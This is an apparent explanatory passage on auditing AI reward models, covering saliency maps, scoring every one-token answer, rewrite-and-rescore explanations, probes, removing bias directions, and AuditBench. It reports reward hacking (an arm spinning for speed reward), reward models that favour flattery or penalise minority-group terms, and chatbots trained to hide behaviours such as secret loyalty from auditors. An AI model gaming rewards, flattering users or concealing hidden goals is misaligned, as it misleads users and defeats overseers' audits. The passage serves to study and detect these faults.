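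The heating objective could go wrong in the same way. If the owner rated only hours when the house was below 20 degrees, the rewards $-|T-20|$ and $T-20$ would fit the ratings equally well, and a controller maximising the second would make the house as hot as possible. A formula search could make this mistake as easily as a network could, but anyone who reads $T-20$ can see that it has no upper limit.

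To diagnose the faults in their networks, Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which plot the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. In the reaching task, the maps showed that joint speed slightly increased the reward, but speed could grow very large, so the robot folded its arm and spun. An auditor should therefore multiply each derivative by the range its input can reach. These maps were readable because the inputs had names such as joint speed. Saliency maps are harder to interpret for a chatbot's reward model, whose inputs are pieces of text.

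Higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour either. When the researchers added noise to the comparisons, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Their vocabularies are finite, so an auditor can ask a question and score every possible one-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten open reward models with vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The method needs only the models' scores, and it ranks every one-token answer.

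Two models from the same developer ranked the vocabulary very differently. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. It also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups appear unusually often in responses that raters reject as unsafe, so the models learn to give the terms themselves low scores.

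They also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that asks which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 topics, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. The visitors don't represent the general population, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

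On these topics, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. An auditor who approves one reward model therefore learns little about another with similar training and a similar leaderboard rank.

When the question changed from "the greatest thing ever" to "the worst thing ever", many tokens scored badly on both. If the scores measured only how well an answer fits, some of the worst answers to the first question should have been among the best answers to the second. In one model, a search for low-scoring short answers turned up "Jews" for both questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this remained true in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question,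 but in only two for a version that asked about the "best" thing.

Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer, since even the smaller vocabulary gives more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used the network's derivatives to decide which tokens to swap. This method requires access to the parameters and can miss the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Many of the high-scoring strings it found were ungrammatical. The researchers also don't know how far these biases carry over to a chatbot trained on the scores, since chatbots rarely answer in one word.

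### Rewriting a response and scoring it again

Auditors can test a neural reward model in the same way as a rubric judge, by editing a response and scoring it again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest which edits to try. Their method takes two responses to the same prompt and works as follows:

1. The explainer names something that the higher-scoring response does and the other doesn't, such as answering the question before giving background.
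2. Another language model adds this feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited versions.
4. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.

The researchers then train the explainer on both the passing and failing explanations. An auditor needs only scores and a language model to do the editing, and gets a list of written rules.

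In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$. One response works through several steps and concludes that $v = 24$, and the other just states that $v = 4$. Both are wrong, since $v$ is −1, but the first scored 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer suggested that the reward model favours step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. This is useful to an auditor because it shows how much credit the model gives for the steps of a wrong solution.

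However, most explanations failed the editing test. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38–48% passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% of explanations from GPT-4o. About a quarter would pass if edits moved the score up or down at random. The explanations did much better on an easier test, in which a language model given only an explanation identified the higher-scoring response 82–92% of the time. Many explanations therefore describe a real difference between the responses that isn't what raised the score, so an auditor should trust only those that pass the editing test.

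He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could help to repair a reward model. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six habits that one model seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, a more confident tone and repeating the user's own details. They added such habits to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses lower. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. These are the scores on a test of resistance to reward hacking, out of 100:

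| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Training on ordinary data instead produced more than half of each improvement, so only the rest can be attributed to the explanations. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on a second test, which measured bias in judging. It raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1.

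The edits can mislead auditors because a language model that adds steps to an answer may also make it longer or more polished, and the score may respond to those changes instead. In the study, two language models graded the edits, and both gave average marks above 9 out of 10. Even with perfect edits, the method can find only features that differ between the responses an auditor examines.

### What a probe can show

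With access to the network, an auditor can look at the numbers it computes just before the score. In the usual design, the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of them:

$$r = w \cdot h.$$

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the response, such as whether it is harmful, from $h$ alone. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With two labels to choose from, the probes averaged 79.6% accuracy on one reward model based on Llama 3.1, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. No model did well on all six properties.

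Probes on five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because they gave every response the more common label. An auditor should compare a probe's accuracy with that of this simple strategy before concluding that a network represents the feature being probed.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose $h$ has two numbers, the reward is $r = 2h_1$, and $h_2$ records the response's length. A probe could read the length exactly, but padding a response would not change its score.

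Huo and colleagues also computed typical values of $h$ for each property and measured how far new responses were from all of them. Some responses were far from every typical value, which suggests that their scores depended on something the six properties don't cover. When the researchers left such responses out of a chatbot's training, its answers beat those of the untrained chatbot 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% when they used every response and 54.3% when they left out the same number at random. An auditor could use these distances to find scores that need a closer look, but couldn't tell from them what the missing property is.

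A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find properties nobody listed in advance. It re-expresses the reward model's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it. He et al. mention recent work that applies the technique to reward models, including a study of safety features.

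### Removing a bias from inside

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used the internal numbers to correct a reward model as well as to study it. For length, they took correct answers to school maths problems in short and long versions, averaged $h$ over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that points from short answers to long ones. They then removed that direction from every response:

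$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With a weighted sum as the final layer, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The first factor measures how far a response lies along the "long" direction, and the second, $w \cdot p$, measures how much the score depended on that direction. If $w \cdot p$ is positive, the long answers scored higher on average than the short ones. An auditor can detect this bias just by comparing the scores, but needs access to the model's internals to remove it this way.

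Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the field, and found faults in all five:

| Bias | What they found | Did removing a direction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Yes |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | Yes |
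| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the place of the correct option | Yes, for three models |
| Agreeing with the user | 24% to 63% agreement with a user's wrong answer | No |
| Writing style | Scores varied with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing | Classed as resistant |

The length result shows that correcting a bias can create the opposite one. The developers of the newer models chose training data to remove the preference for long answers, but some of these models then gave a short wrong answer a higher score than a long correct one.

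For the fourth row, the researchers counted only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. They could not reduce its agreement with users who were wrong without either reducing its agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so the network doesn't seem to represent flattery in a separate direction.

Where the correction worked, it barely reduced general accuracy. Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered the average on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the right strength of correction differed between models. In a test of whether the models rewarded high stated confidence only when the answer was correct, full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Developers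 therefore have to retest the correction on each reward model.

### Audits with a known answer

All of these methods find some faults, but nobody knows how many they miss in a real reward model. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault and asking an auditor to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with chatbots. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the copies not to reveal it when asked.

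The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each chatbot 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
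| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper | Control over the input format | 51.6% |
| Pushing the internal numbers towards honesty | Internal numbers | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of inputs seems to have mattered more than the techniques. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of chatbots. Some other internal tools helped, mainly on the chatbots that were easiest to audit. Those chatbots had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in hiding it.

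Some tools produced good evidence that the agent didn't use well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes barely used a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. A stronger agent or a skilled person might do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would have to check all ten.

The results also don't transfer directly to reward models. The three best techniques rely on what a chatbot inadvertently reveals in conversation, so none of them would work on a reward model, which returns only a number. The finding about varied inputs is more likely to carry over, since token search and rewriting depend on trying many inputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases in a rubric judge are closer to a test of reward model auditing, and someone could run the same kind of contest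 with neural reward models.

### How far researchers can explain a network

A full explanation of how a network computes its score would make many of these experiments unnecessary, but leading research teams have moved away from that goal. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

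Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. The company already uses them in monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This work concerns language models in general, but the tools might also help someone audit a reward model. The auditor would still need to run experiments to check any description of a score, even a fluent one.

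### Which methods also work on a formula

None of these experiments can guarantee anything about every input. Token search comes closest, but it covers only one-token answers to the prompts an auditor chooses. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ ten-token answers. A guarantee would require formal verification, which so far works only on much smaller networks.

Methods that need only scores work on any reward, including a formula. An auditor can change the temperature in the heating objective and recalculate the score, just as they would rewrite a response and score it again for a neural reward model. With a few lines of algebra, they can do this for every temperature at once. Saliency maps also apply to formulas, since they plot the same partial effects that an auditor can derive from the formula itself.

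Probes, sparse autoencoders and the removal of directions would be pointless on the heating formula, which has no hidden representation to examine. An auditor can remove length from $x_1 + 2x_2$ by deleting $x_1$. But if a neural judge supplies $x_2$, the auditor still has to test the judge for length bias by experiment, as with a neural reward model.
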